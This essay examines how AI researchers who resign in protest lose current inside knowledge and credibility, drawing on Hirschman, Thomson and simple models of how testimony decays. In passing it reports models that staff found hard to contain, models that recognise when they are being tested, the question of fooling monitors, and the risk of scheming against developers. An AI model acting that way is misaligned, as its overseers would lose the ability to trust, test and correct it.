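# Loss of insider knowledge and credibility after AI researchers resign in protest

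## What a researcher gives up by leaving

A protest exit means leaving an employer, or refusing its work, over an objection that the person makes public. Over the past few years, several researchers have left AI companies in this way, warning that the industry is racing towards catastrophe. One of the most recent is Jacob Coxon, who worked on training methods at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. When he quit in September 2026, he accused both companies of acting irresponsibly (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*).

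A researcher who resigns in protest can speak somewhat more freely, but loses the access that informed their criticism. The former employer can also easily dismiss them as disgruntled or out of date, sometimes fairly. How much weight a warning loses when its author resigns depends partly on how much employees know that outsiders don't.

### Why outsiders depend on employees

Inside knowledge is what employees know, and the public does not, about unreleased models, training and safety methods, plans, and how decisions are made. In AI it covers a lot, because a company can use its strongest model internally for years without ever selling it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on this practice, pointed to evidence that companies already use systems internally, sometimes long before release, and may have good commercial reasons to keep their most advanced ones internal permanently.

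*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on interviews with more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI. They said that by late 2026 both companies held models far more powerful than any they had released, and that staff had found these models difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. The public learned of the debate because these people talked to a reporter, and the article names none of them.

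Companies disclose some things voluntarily, but they largely choose what to include. In August 2026 Anthropic described an unreleased "Model 2" that its staff used heavily for coding and generating data, and said it had no plans to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). California's AI safety law, SB 53, requires developers to send the state quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, and the European Union's code of practice asks developers to describe how they use each model. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) pointed out in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that neither specifies which facts about internal use the public should get. Their list of questions for companies covers information that outsiders usually cannot look up, such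 as how long internal models run without a human steering them, what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and whether the company has tested if a model can consistently fool the systems that monitor it. An engineer on the right team could easily answer some of these questions.

Regulators are not much better informed than the public. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes a circular problem in which oversight requires information that only oversight could compel. Employees who talk are one of the few other sources of that information. In the June 2024 open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, thirteen current and former employees said of AI companies that people in their position are "among the few people who can hold them accountable to the public". *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) also describes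 whistleblowers as critical to exposing misconduct and systemic risks.

Even employees have limited knowledge, because companies keep some projects from most of their own staff, and employees learn about rival companies much as everyone else does. In *How useful is the information you get*, Buck, an AI safety researcher outside the companies with many friends in the industry, guessed that a technical employee closes more than half of the information gap between someone like him and the company's chief executive. He ranked knowledge of safety work highest, meaning how companies train models to behave, which problems come up, and what staff do about them. Early knowledge of what new models can do came second, and secret algorithms came last. He also valued knowing how particular people react to evidence that a model has aims its developers did not intend, and whether they would decide well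 under pressure. No company could classify this as confidential, but outsiders can hardly judge it.

Insiders disagree about how much proprietary information should change anyone's view of the danger from AI. Some told Buck that what they saw at work had moderately shifted their view, while others said it made no great difference. If the second group is right, a researcher who leaves gives up less than it seems.

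### What ends on the last day

Open Security Architecture's *PS-04 Personnel Termination* sets out a standard security procedure for departures. The employer disables the leaver's access to its systems, revokes passwords and other credentials, collects keys, passes and manuals, holds an exit interview about information security, and keeps control of the files that the person used to manage. An AI researcher who leaves therefore loses access to unreleased models, internal documents, experiment results and planning meetings. The researcher also loses daily contact with colleagues, which may matter as much as the documents. If the researcher later doubts a claim about a model's safety, they have to argue from memory, without the internal tests that an employee may be able to run the same afternoon.

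Researchers who leave now lose more inside information than they would have two years ago. Miles Brundage advised OpenAI's leadership on its readiness for highly capable AI until he left in 2024. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, he accepted that he would "lose access to some information about the state-of-the-art" but thought that public information was enough to justify urgency. He had reason to be relaxed about the loss, because he saw no large gap at the time between what the laboratories had and what anyone could use. The people who spoke to Mills in November 2026 described a very large one. Public information may still justify urgency, but outsiders can now learn much less from it about the models that worry insiders most.

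Researchers who leave still keep their memories, technical skill, reputation and friends inside the company. Someone who has helped write a company's safety reports will read the next one more shrewdly than a stranger would. Buck, who has never had insider access, hears a reasonable amount from company staff, though those he knows through AI safety usually tell him only what their employers would approve of. Commercially sensitive facts mostly stay inside the company, apart from the occasional leak. If a friend does tell a former researcher something sensitive, repeating it in public could expose the friend.

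OpenAI's (2026) policy on raising concerns bans both current and former employees from revealing trade secrets, except in reports that the law protects. A person who resigns therefore regains more freedom to give opinions than to publish documents. This makes any records they may lawfully hold valuable, since a dated memo does not depend on anyone's recollection.

### Two different losses

When people say that a former insider's word is worth less, they may mean either of two things.

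One thing a researcher gives up by leaving is current knowledge of the company. The company keeps changing, so what the researcher knows describes it less and less accurately. Staleness is the degree to which conditions inside a company may have changed since a witness last saw them. It grows from zero on the day of departure, at a rate that depends on how fast the company replaces its models, methods and managers.

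The other loss is credibility. People believe the researcher less, even if what the researcher knows is still current, and this can begin immediately. Three days after Coxon announced his resignation, the conservative site Townhall published *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher* (Bolt, 2026) under a headline saying that the story had become "a lot more complicated". A headline on a partisan site is weak evidence of what most readers thought of Coxon, but it appeared when almost nothing he knew about Anthropic could have gone out of date.

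Leaving can also raise a speaker's credibility. Brundage observed that policymakers and others often dismiss claims of rapid AI progress as hype when they come from the industry, and he looked forward to making those claims from outside it. Coxon told Mills (2026), in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, that he had left before any of his Anthropic shares vested and so had nothing to gain from a higher valuation. He still held shares in OpenAI. An audience may still suspect a former employee of acting on a grudge, just as it may suspect a current one of promoting the company. Finding out which suspicion does more damage would require experiments on how people judge witnesses.

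It helps to distinguish lost knowledge from lost credibility because they call for different remedies. A researcher whose knowledge is out of date needs new access to information, through either people still inside or outside inspectors, and until then listeners are right to discount the testimony. If the audience merely distrusts people who quit, new access will not help much, but documents and agreement from former colleagues might. Some distrust is reasonable, since people do leave jobs with grudges.

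### Four courses open to a worried researcher

A researcher who thinks their employer is doing something dangerous can stay silent and keep their job, shares and access, but harm may then occur without anyone having been warned. Outsiders can't tell whether a silent researcher is worried or content.

Internal dissent means objecting to colleagues, managers or the board while still employed. The researcher keeps full access and a chance to change the decision directly, but risks retaliation and may have no effect that outsiders can see. Companies now have formal channels for dissent. OpenAI, for example, has run an anonymous reporting line since 2024. SB 53, according to the text on FindLaw, requires large developers to give certain employees an anonymous way to report catastrophic dangers, to send monthly updates to whoever filed the report, and to share reports with officers and directors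 every quarter. But *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, from the legal research group LawAI, warned that companies can probably work out who filed a report, and that the law does not explicitly bar them from trying.

The best-known cases don't show how often internal dissent succeeds. *What Happens When AI Insiders Speak Up?*, a collection by AIWI, an organisation that supports whistleblowers in AI, covers six named people at AI and other technology companies. All six tried internal channels before going outside. But AIWI chose people who ended up going public, so the collection leaves out anyone whose manager listened and fixed the problem.

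A current employee who publicly criticises the employer's conduct or contradicts its message gives outsiders fresh knowledge from a named witness, but risks losing the job. Two Anthropic researchers dissented this way when they publicly agreed with parts of Coxon's warning, as Nolan reported. The law offers such employees little protection. SB 53 protects certain reports to the state's attorney general, federal authorities and responsible people within the company, but LawAI found no explicit protection for going to the public, even when danger is imminent. The signatures on the 2024 open letter suggest how employees weighed the risk. All four current OpenAI employees who signed it did so anonymously, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee of any company to sign by name.

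A researcher can take the same course more cautiously by speaking anonymously through a journalist. AIWI counted sixteen such cases in about a year, far more than those in which the person was named. Anonymity gives the source some protection, but readers can't judge who is talking or how close that person was to the events. The protection can also fail. According to AIWI, OpenAI's security team built a version of ChatGPT that compared news stories containing leaked information with internal messages to find out which employees had seen the information. Much of the risk depends on the employer. Some AI companies publish whistleblowing policies, while others have a reputation for cracking down on dissenters, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*.

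The last option is to resign and criticise the employer publicly. Researchers who do this remain free to criticise, within the limits of any agreements they have signed, and visibly give something up to do so. They risk losing income, unvested shares and future work, and their warnings may become outdated or be distrusted. They will also rarely regain their access, whereas researchers who argue internally can still resign later. That is a reason to try the other options first, unless the matter is urgent or the researcher's own work is part of the problem.

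### What time does to a claim

Outdated knowledge weakens some of a witness's claims more than others. Coxon's interview with Mills contains claims about the past, the present and the future. He said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, an account favourable to the company. He also said that models know when researchers are testing them, and called this "just a daily fact of working with these AIs". Finally, he predicted that a company under pressure to race will have to cut corners, and much of the alarm lay in this prediction.

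Leaving a company does not make a researcher's claims about past events out of date. If a manager overruled a safety team in March, that remains true however long ago the researcher left, and pointing out that she has not worked there for two years does not rebut it. Memory does fade, which is a reason to look for documents. The event may also matter less once the manager has gone or the policy has changed, which is a reason to ask what has happened since.

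Claims about present conditions are the most affected as a departed researcher's knowledge goes out of date. "The company has no reliable way to monitor its models" is testimony on the day the researcher leaves, but six months later the same statement is an inference from old testimony. The company may well be correct if it replies that its critic is out of date, although it could also show what has changed.

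Coxon's forecast rests partly on a general argument about competition, which anyone can assess and which is just as strong after the person making it changes jobs. It may also rest on a sense of how particular leaders behave under pressure, which came from working inside and will go out of date. Because events can confirm a forecast, a researcher who leaves and predicts well may become more credible even with less inside knowledge.

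The value of leaving depends on what the researcher has to tell outsiders. Someone with a dated record of one bad decision might lose little by resigning, and might still be worth hearing years later. But if the warning is about a model the company is training now, a colleague who stayed could soon be the better witness, provided they can speak.

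## Theories of leaving, staying and being believed

Most theory about protest exit starts from the economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice and Loyalty* (1970), which describes what people do when a firm, an organisation or a country gets worse. They can leave, which he called exit, or complain and try to put things right, which he called voice. Loyalty makes them slower to leave and more willing to use voice. Current employees who dissent, internally or in public, are using voice. A protest exit combines exit and voice, because the researcher leaves and explains why.

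Outsiders can learn little from an unexplained resignation except that something may be wrong. Even people close to the industry can disagree about what a farewell message meant. In the comments on Buck's *Ten people on the inside* (2025), an essay on what a few worried employees could achieve at a careless AI company, readers argued about how many people had left OpenAI because of its safety policies. One counted around six who had criticised the company's attitude to risk when they left. A former employee then said that untrustworthy leadership had been a significant reason for leaving, and that bad safety policies had not. The former employee added that if the policies had been the reason, they would have tried harder to find out what security measures OpenAI had, and would have objected to specific ones internally before leaving.

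### How exit and voice affect each other

Managers have more reason to listen to a complaint if the person complaining could leave and the departure would hurt. Gehlbach's *A Formal Model of Exit and Voice* analyses this using game theory. In the model, exit causes losses, but an organisation's leaders can prevent it by choosing a different policy. Members also give something up to gain a say in policy, and in return they get a share of whatever everyone gains from avoiding the exit. So a researcher whose departure would stall a project or make headlines has much more bargaining power than one the company could replace in a week. The threat to leave also has to be believable, and a researcher who has told everyone they will never leave has lost most of that power.

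Once the researcher leaves, the employer no longer faces the threat of that departure and has lost an internal critic. Hirschman had noticed a similar loss in the Nigerian railways, which did not improve when customers switched to road transport. The customers who left were the ones who cared most about quality and would have complained loudest. A state school can likewise lose the people best able to point out what has gone wrong when the most demanding parents move their children to private schools. Hirschman wrote that in such cases the departure of an organisation's most valuable members "fatally weakened" voice.

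An AI company could go the same way. If its most worried researchers resign one by one, each may be right to go, and the company may still end up with nobody who objects in meetings. Buck's advice follows this logic. In the comments on *Ten people on the inside*, he said he usually advises people against leaving a company with very few safety staff, though his advice depends on their skills. He did not think the argument applied to Anthropic, where many people would try to implement reasonable safety techniques and one more makes less difference. So the harm an exit does to internal dissent depends heavily on who remains.

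Exit does not always silence the people left behind. Hirschman originally argued that easier exit meant less voice, and he pointed out that Latin American rulers had long encouraged their opponents to go into exile for this reason. A non-disparagement agreement, in which a departing employee promises not to criticise the company, can also keep critics quiet. But in 1993 Hirschman acknowledged that the opposite had happened in East Germany in 1989, when the growing number of people leaving the country drove those who wanted to stay to demand change in the streets. Coxon's resignation had a small effect of this kind, since two Anthropic colleagues publicly agreed with parts of his warning.

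The book also treated exit as mostly painless and voice as burdensome, which fits a shopper changing brands better than a researcher with unvested shares. Hirschman later reconsidered his view of voice, after the protests over the invasion of Cambodia and the Kent State shootings reminded him that people sometimes find speaking out rewarding in itself. A researcher whose friends all think the AI companies are reckless may lose money by resigning but gain a lot of approval. An observer judging how much the researcher sacrificed should count both.

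### The effectiveness trap

Towards the end of the book, Hirschman discussed how reluctant American officials are to resign in protest. In *How Could Vietnam Happen?*, James Thomson (1968) had already described this reluctance. He was an East Asia specialist at the State Department and the White House from 1961 to 1966, and had growing doubts about the war while he worked there. He wanted to know why able people with doubts like his had so little effect.

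Much of Thomson's answer is what he called the "effectiveness" trap. An official's most important asset is a reputation for being effective, which is a mixture of training, style and connections, and the worst thing colleagues can whisper is that someone is losing it. To protect it, officials choose their battles. They give way on today's issue to have influence on a later one, and when the later one arrives the same reasoning applies again. The trap keeps officials from objecting strongly inside the government and from resigning, because resignation gives up even the small chance of preventing a few bad things. Thomson thought the trap was stronger in Washington than in parliamentary systems, where a minister who resigns can go back to being a member of parliament. He thought it affected older officials as well as young ones. Some of the most senior, whose wealth and fame were already secure,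 stayed silent to keep their connection with power.

Those who did speak up met a friendlier obstacle, which Thomson called the domestication of dissenters. When George Ball, the Undersecretary of State, began to express doubts about Vietnam, his colleagues encouraged him to become the in-house devil's advocate and from time to time asked him for the case against escalation. Ball presumably felt he had fought for what was right, the others felt they had given the opposing view a full hearing, and the escalation continued. President Johnson is said to have greeted another doubter, Bill Moyers, as "Mr. Stop-the-Bombing". Thomson admitted that he enjoyed it when his superior called him his "favorite dove".

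The government also used its doubters in public relations, because they were good at calming worried outsiders. A White House colleague of Thomson's who had worked on Indochina since 1954 spent three quarters of his working days answering important critics and meeting delegations of Quakers, clergymen and academics. The doubters had orders to keep such people away from the policymakers. Thomson had to prepare a pamphlet called *Why Vietnam*, and fought unsuccessfully to put a question mark after the title. Some critics of AI companies similarly complain that the work of safety teams gives the companies an excuse to keep building.

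This is one man's account of one government, and it can't show what would have happened if Ball had resigned in 1965. Thomson allowed that things might then have got worse faster. His testimony had lost little value in the two years since he left, though, because most of it concerns meetings and conversations he took part in. Leaving had even added to it, because back among students in Cambridge, Massachusetts, he was shocked to realise that these young men were potentially some of the numbers on the planners' charts. People inside an organisation can have the facts and still miss what they mean, and a former insider may see their meaning better after some time away.

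The trap is probably worse for someone who believes that the most dangerous decisions are still to come, as many AI safety researchers do, because using influence on any present disagreement then looks like a waste. Hirschman observed that the more harm an organisation might do, the more strongly its worried members feel they have to stay to prevent the worst. He thought this was usually an excuse for opportunism, but he grudgingly conceded that if an institution could cause an ultimate disaster, it might be as well to have some doubters still inside when the crisis came.

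### What a resignation tells an outsider

Signal value is how far a statement or act should move a reasonable observer's belief about conditions inside a company. The likelihood ratio puts a number on it. Take the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, and divide it by the probability of seeing the same evidence if the claim is false. The observer then multiplies the odds they gave the claim beforehand by this ratio:

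odds afterwards = odds beforehand × likelihood ratio

Suppose a researcher resigns and says that the company has no reliable way to monitor its strongest models. Suppose also that the chance of such a resignation was 11% if the claim is true and 2% if it is false (both numbers are invented). The resignation is then 5.5 times as likely if the claim is true. Even dramatic evidence should not change anyone's mind if it is equally likely either way, because the ratio is then 1.

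A sacrifice raises the ratio, because people who don't believe their own accusation are less willing to give something up to make it. If the loss of unvested shares would deter a quarter of the researchers with a true accusation and half of those with a false one, the chances fall to 8.25% and 1%, and the ratio rises to about 8. However, a sacrifice is mainly evidence of sincerity, and sincere people can be wrong. The sacrifice may also distort what they say later. Hirschman observed that because emigrants give up so much to leave, they feel a strong need to like the new country, so the old one "will appear more abominable than ever". A researcher who gave up a lot of money to leave an AI company may well come to remember it as worse than it was.

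A similar distortion affects people who stay. Hirschman expected people who had given up a lot to get into a country to put off admitting doubts about it, then to speak up with unusual force once they could no longer suppress them. Jobs at the leading AI companies are very hard to get, and if that makes employees slow to admit doubts, a complaint from one of them deserves some extra weight.

A suspected grudge lowers the ratio by giving the speaker a reason to make the accusation even if it is false. A researcher may also want to save face, since, as one commenter on *Ten people on the inside* pointed out, quitting over safety sounds better than quitting over poor performance. If motives like these raised the chance of a false accusation from 2% to 5.5%, the ratio in the example would fall from 5.5 to 2. An observer who suspects a grudge should therefore give the accusation less weight, but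 should not ignore it.

Employer vetting mainly makes employees' praise less credible. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith announced in late 2025 that he was joining Anthropic to help design the character of its model Claude. He said that he had shown the post to Anthropic's communications staff before publishing it, and that he was speaking only for himself. It was to his credit that he disclosed this. The staff may have changed nothing, but readers can't know what the post would have said without vetting. If employees publish favourable statements whether conditions are good or bad, those statements have a likelihood ratio close to 1, so they are weak evidence that conditions are good. Equity also makes praise less credible. A commenter on the post asked Carlsmith why he felt comfortable accepting equity, when his work might lead him to conclude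 that further training was unsafe and he could then lose a huge sum.

Criticism from a current employee can be strong evidence because it goes against the employee's financial interest and may put their job at risk. It is harder to judge if it has passed through the communications department, which may have softened it. Employees' silence is almost no evidence of what they think. Thomson's colleagues kept quiet when they were worried, and presumably would have done the same if they had been content.

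### How testimony ages

The likelihood ratio describes belief on the day of the resignation. A simple model can extend it over time. Suppose that the conditions a witness described change at random, at a constant rate k. The probability that they have not changed by time t is then e^(−kt). If they have not changed, the listener should believe the claim as much as they did just after the resignation, a probability written p0. If they have changed, the testimony no longer helps, and the listener falls back on the base rate b, which is how often the claim would be true of a similar company that nobody had testified about. Weighting the two possibilities by their probabilities gives

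p(t) = b + (p0 − b)e^(−kt)

Belief starts at p0 and falls towards b. The testimony's half-life, the time it takes to lose half its effect, is ln 2 / k, or about 0.69 / k.

All the numbers in the following example are invented. Before the resignation, an observer thinks there is a 30% chance that the company cannot reliably monitor its models, so b = 0.30. Those are odds of 0.30 to 0.70, or about 0.43. A resignation with a likelihood ratio of 5.5 raises the odds to about 2.36, which is a probability of about 0.70. Belief then depends on the half-life:

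| Months since the resignation | Half-life of 6 months | Half-life of 24 months | Claim about a past event (k = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 6 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| 12 | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| 24 | 0.325 | 0.50 | 0.70 |

With the shorter half-life, the resignation has lost three quarters of its effect after one year and nearly all of it after two, while a claim about a past event keeps its full effect.

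Now suppose a colleague who stayed makes a fresh statement to the same effect. The colleague has given up less and chosen their words more carefully, so the ratio is only 1.5. Heard alone, the statement raises belief from 0.30 to 0.39. It would have been much weaker evidence than the resignation on the day of the resignation, but with a six-month half-life it becomes the stronger evidence after about 13 months. With a 24-month half-life, this takes about 51 months. If the colleague speaks more bluntly and the ratio is 3, the statement raises belief to 0.56 and, with a six-month half-life, becomes the stronger evidence in under four months. How long a resignation remains the better evidence therefore depends on how fast the company changes and how frankly those who stay can talk.

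The colleague's cautious statement overtakes the resignation sooner if the critic loses credibility. If a suspected grudge cuts the resignation's ratio from 5.5 to 2, p0 is only 0.46, and with a six-month half-life this happens after about five months instead of 13. A company that wants to limit the damage from a resignation can therefore gain by attacking the critic's motives early and then waiting.

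An observer can combine the testimony of both witnesses. With the six-month half-life, belief is 0.40 a year after the resignation. If the colleague then makes the cautious statement, the observer multiplies the odds by 1.5, which raises belief to 0.50, higher than either witness could raise it alone at that point. This assumes that the colleague has their own evidence and isn't just repeating the former employee.

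The model is crude because it assumes steady change, while a company may change little for months and then replace its main AI model or its head of safety in a week. It also often undervalues old testimony, because it assumes that after a change the company is no more likely to have the problem than any similar company. If the same leaders are still in charge and under the same competitive pressure, a company that neglected monitoring in the spring will probably neglect it in the autumn, even with a new AI model and a new monitoring team.

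The model also leaves out any effect of the resignation itself. Embarrassment might push the company to fix the problem, which would quickly make the warning out of date. Or losing a vocal critic might make the problem worse, as in Hirschman's railway example, and a listener who let belief sink back to the base rate would then be wrong.

The value of k has to come from evidence. Buck guesses that working inside an AI company is as good as seeing 2.5 months into the future (Buck). That is an estimate of how far ahead of him employees are, which is related to k but not the same.

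### Waiting for the critical moment

If fresh testimony is so valuable, a worried researcher has a reason to stay until there is something decisive to report. A researcher who stays can still resign later, and may be the only one able to warn that a dangerous point is near. This is a common argument for safety-minded people to work at AI companies. Opponents reply that its supporters expect too much of the person who stays.

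Access is one problem, because companies worried about leaks are likely to reserve the most important information for senior people, and to restrict it further as the stakes rise. Thomson saw this in Washington, where senior generalists took over more completely from the specialists as Vietnam became more sensitive, and in a crisis the briefing papers became "too sensitive" for specialists even to review. Commenters on *Ten people on the inside* imagined something similar at AI companies. One suggested that automation might let a company run its most important project with a small trusted group, without the rest of the staff knowing. Another thought staff could be unaware even without deliberate secrecy, since information spreads poorly by default in any fast-moving organisation of more than a thousand people.

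Some senior employees already say privately that they would blow the whistle on an imminent danger, and a new recruit is unlikely to see more than they do. This seems a nearly decisive argument against joining a company to keep watch. It is a much weaker argument against staying for someone who already tests unreleased models and would be among the first to see an alarming result.

A public alarm is also hard to repeat. Even if the law prevents a company from firing the whistleblower, managers can move them away from sensitive work. An employee who knows this will save the warning for the best occasion and may wait too long, which is Thomson's trap again with more at stake.

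Those who favour staying can answer that most objections are smaller than this and don't use up all of a person's influence. *What should you do next?*, a page from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, reports that current OpenAI employees raised concerns about the company's political activities, in public and in private, and that OpenAI responded with clarifications and commitments. The page urges insiders to use their influence while they have it, so there was good reason to choose a successful example. Still, the example shows that employees of an AI company have sometimes criticised it and got something in return. Ball, too, was able to speak against escalation repeatedly, but his difficulty was that everybody had come to expect it.

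The objection about clarity is the hardest to answer. There may never be one moment when the danger becomes obvious. Opponents of the companies think there is already plenty of evidence of recklessness, and that if it hasn't moved governments, an insider can't easily know what would. Something that alarms a person who works with a model every day may look to a politician like an odd line in a log file. Meanwhile the insider keeps waiting for clearer evidence. Thomson and his colleagues kept going through 1965 and 1966 by hoping for peace talks within six months, because they thought things could not go on as they were.

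Part of the reply is that insiders can produce clear evidence instead of waiting to come across it. *Ten people on the inside* describes a hypothetical company that is rushing and pays only lip service to safety, where ten employees are seriously worried that its AI might act against its developers' intentions. Buck's list of things they could do starts with building concrete evidence of the risk, so that others become willing to act. One commenter thought this would go well with whistleblowing and anonymous leaks. Another warned that an irresponsible company might forbid them to publish the research or try to stop it altogether.

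Buck also argued that the ten could do good without raising an alarm. They could put safety measures in place and research how to make models trustworthy, provided that their measures needed few resources and gave other teams almost no extra work. He concluded that ten such people are "much better than zero" and could substantially reduce the danger. If he is right, staying does some good even if no critical moment arrives.

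Several readers thought that Buck had overestimated what the ten could do. He sometimes imagined them with 3% of the company's computing power. One critic put the figure nearer 0.3%, but thought that would still be enough for some useful safety work. He also said that almost every useful measure affects other people's work, and suspected that Buck underestimated how complicated large companies' systems are. Buck's side replied that the critic was generalising too much from Google, but agreed that at least some of the ten would need political skills that are unusual among safety researchers. Another commenter feared that a company might decide that people with such worries constantly cause trouble, and stop hiring them.

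People also disagree about what would happen if all the safety staff left. Defenders of staying worry that the companies would replace them with less careful people. Some opponents think that almost nothing inside the companies would change, because safety staff already have so little influence, and that those who left would be free to campaign for regulation. The two sides can't both be right about how much influence safety staff have, and neither has offered much evidence beyond examples.

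Another calculation with invented numbers shows what the option to leave later is worth. Suppose a researcher who waits has a 50% chance of seeing decisive evidence, then a 50% chance of recognising it and speaking up in time, and then a 50% chance of convincing anyone who matters. The plan works one time in eight, so if waiting has no other benefit, the late warning would have to be worth more than eight times as much as a resignation today to justify waiting.

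It might be worth that much. With a six-month half-life, a resignation today will have lost most of its effect if governments make their decision in two years, whereas a warning given the week they decide would have lost none. The calculation also slightly undervalues waiting, because a researcher who never sees anything decisive can still resign over what they already know, and may do useful work in the meantime. But it overvalues waiting by assuming that the researcher won't change. Pay, friendships and the pleasure of being consulted make leaving harder each year, and if the chance of speaking up in time falls from one half to one tenth, the plan works only one time in 40.

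So the option to leave is worth having only for people who would use it. 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?*, which is based partly on surveys of people the organisation regards as experts, concludes that such a job may be the best choice for some of its readers and extremely harmful for others, and that anyone who takes one must be willing to leave if the work turns out to be harmful. Others have suggested ways to stay willing, such as living on much less than the salary, keeping close friends outside the company, and stating publicly in advance what would make them resign. Stating this in advance would also help with the problem of clarity, because the researcher would decide what would justify resigning before having a strong reason to decide that nothing does.

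## How quickly inside knowledge goes out of date

A researcher's inside knowledge can lose its value after they resign in two ways, sometimes months apart. The company may change, making the knowledge outdated, or the public may learn what the researcher knew. Anthropic uses classifiers, programs that screen conversations, to stop its models from helping anyone make a biological weapon, and first released models with these safeguards in May 2025. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that the classifiers did not run on contractors' chats until April 2026, a gap the company disclosed that August. If someone who knew about the gap had left in June 2025, their knowledge would have stayed accurate for another ten months and unknown to the public for fourteen.

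### Buck's crystal ball

Nobody has measured how long inside knowledge usually lasts. The closest thing to an estimate comes from Buck, who compared the private information he would get from a job at a frontier AI company, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, with knowing today what he would otherwise know some months from now. His median guess in 2026 was that the job's information would be as useful for making AI go well as a 2.5-month head start. He left out the job's other benefits, such as doing research with the newest models.

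The number is small because Buck thinks AI companies have few private facts that matter for safety. His main example of one that does matter is how they do character training, which shapes a model's values and manner. He thinks outsiders know very little about how the leading companies do it, or how they combine it with the training that makes models more capable. Those details could help predict whether a model would scheme against its developers. One of his readers replied that character training is already fairly open, since OpenAI and Anthropic both write about the character they want their models to have, and Anthropic has worked on an open implementation. An open version may still differ from what a company does with its best models.

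Early access to new models used to give employees more of an advantage than it does now. OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4, the long first stage of training, about seven months before releasing it. It kept o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, secret for about ten months. Buck thinks competition has since pushed companies to release most models soon after finishing them. Even with Mythos, which Anthropic did not then plan to release, the company published test results about a month after its staff got the model. Other dates roughly support his account. A chart reproduced in Brinton's *If it's not safe for the public, it's not safe* shows that most Anthropic employees could use an early version of Mythos by late February 2026, and Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on the model is dated 7 April.

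The fall from ten months to one is partly due to how he counted. For GPT-4 he counted from the end of pretraining to public release. For o1 he started from the first known sign of the project. For Mythos he counted from internal use to published test results, which don't let outsiders run their own experiments or learn how the company achieved that performance. Anthropic credited the gains it could identify in Mythos to human research but would not share the details, according to *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the model's sudden jump in capability.

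Buck also doubts that employees see very far ahead. The reception of ChatGPT seems to have surprised even the people who built it, and the Chinese model DeepSeek v3 was better than most employees of American companies had expected.

He ranks secret algorithms last partly because open-weight models, which anyone can download, are not far behind proprietary ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how long open-weight models took to match scores that proprietary models had already reached. On 3 December 2026 the best of them, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo was 177. If outsiders can catch up in three months, either the leading companies' secrets get out, other people rediscover them, or they weren't essential.

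Buck could name three past secrets, all now largely public, that he would have liked to know for safety reasons. Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic understood the Chinchilla scaling laws, which describe how to divide computing power between a larger model and more training data, before DeepMind published them. OpenAI's staff probably also knew long before outsiders that more reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) on multi-step tasks would not be enough for massive gains. OpenAI was also secretive at first about applying reinforcement learning to a model's written reasoning.

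The evidence from open-weight models is weaker than it appears. Their developers probably train them partly on the output of stronger proprietary models, a method called distillation, so a small gap in scores can hide a larger gap in know-how. Buck conceded this in a footnote. One reader had the impression that companies have kept many trade secrets from public research, and couldn't reconcile this with open models being so close. The reader suggested that distillation might explain it, that the open models might not be that good, or that the secrets might not matter much. Raschka's comparison also covers only released models, so the lag behind companies' best internal models must be longer.

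Buck wrote that he wasn't very sure of his 2.5-month estimate. It is similar to the median view of the company staff he asked, but he wanted someone to do a proper survey. The estimate is one well-connected researcher's judgement of how useful the information would be to him. A legislator without his contacts would learn much more from an insider, and the information would stay new for longer. The estimate also doesn't account for credibility, since a listener has to believe information before finding it useful.

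One of his readers, who seemed to know the companies well, also objected that some people inside work on an idea years before anyone knows whether it will succeed, and that watching them is far more informative than reading social media. A second reader pointed out that employees can run experiments and question others who have run them, which teaches them more than reading the results. A researcher who leaves loses these opportunities at once. The second reader added that working at an AI company can also make people understand less. Employees who are sure their company has the secret to some capability may ignore outside research on it, much as established firms have known about start-ups but dismissed them as irrelevant.

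### What this implies for people who leave

Buck was writing about taking a job, so applying his estimate to people who leave one is an inference. If insiders are only a few months ahead, most of what a departing researcher knows about models and algorithms should become public within months. Knowledge of people, incentives and unpublished practice may last longer.

However, the 2.5 months doesn't measure how long inside knowledge stays secret. The crystal ball would show Buck news about every company, while the job would show him the secrets of one, and some of those might never come out. He could value the two equally even if half of what he learned on the job became public within a week and the other half stayed private for ten years. His examples support the inference better, since in them model capabilities became public within ten months and the big algorithmic secrets eventually did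 too.

Knowledge of what the best models can do goes out of date fastest. On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, published forecasts for the year. The best model METR had measured could complete about half of the software tasks that take a human expert five hours, and her median guess was that this task length would reach 24 hours by December. By early March, Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after its predecessor, had reached about 12 hours. That measurement was very uncertain, with a range from 5 to 66 hours, but in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) already thought her forecasts were much too conservative. A researcher who resigned in January and relied on memory to describe the best models would have been out of date by spring.

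Plans can change just as quickly. *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) quotes the head of Codex, OpenAI's coding product, as saying that getting the Astra model before its release raised the team's productivity so much that they moved some plans forward by six months, from the middle of 2027 to the company's 2026 developer conference. Someone who left shortly before the team got Astra would have misled anyone who relied on their knowledge of the schedule, even though they remembered it correctly.

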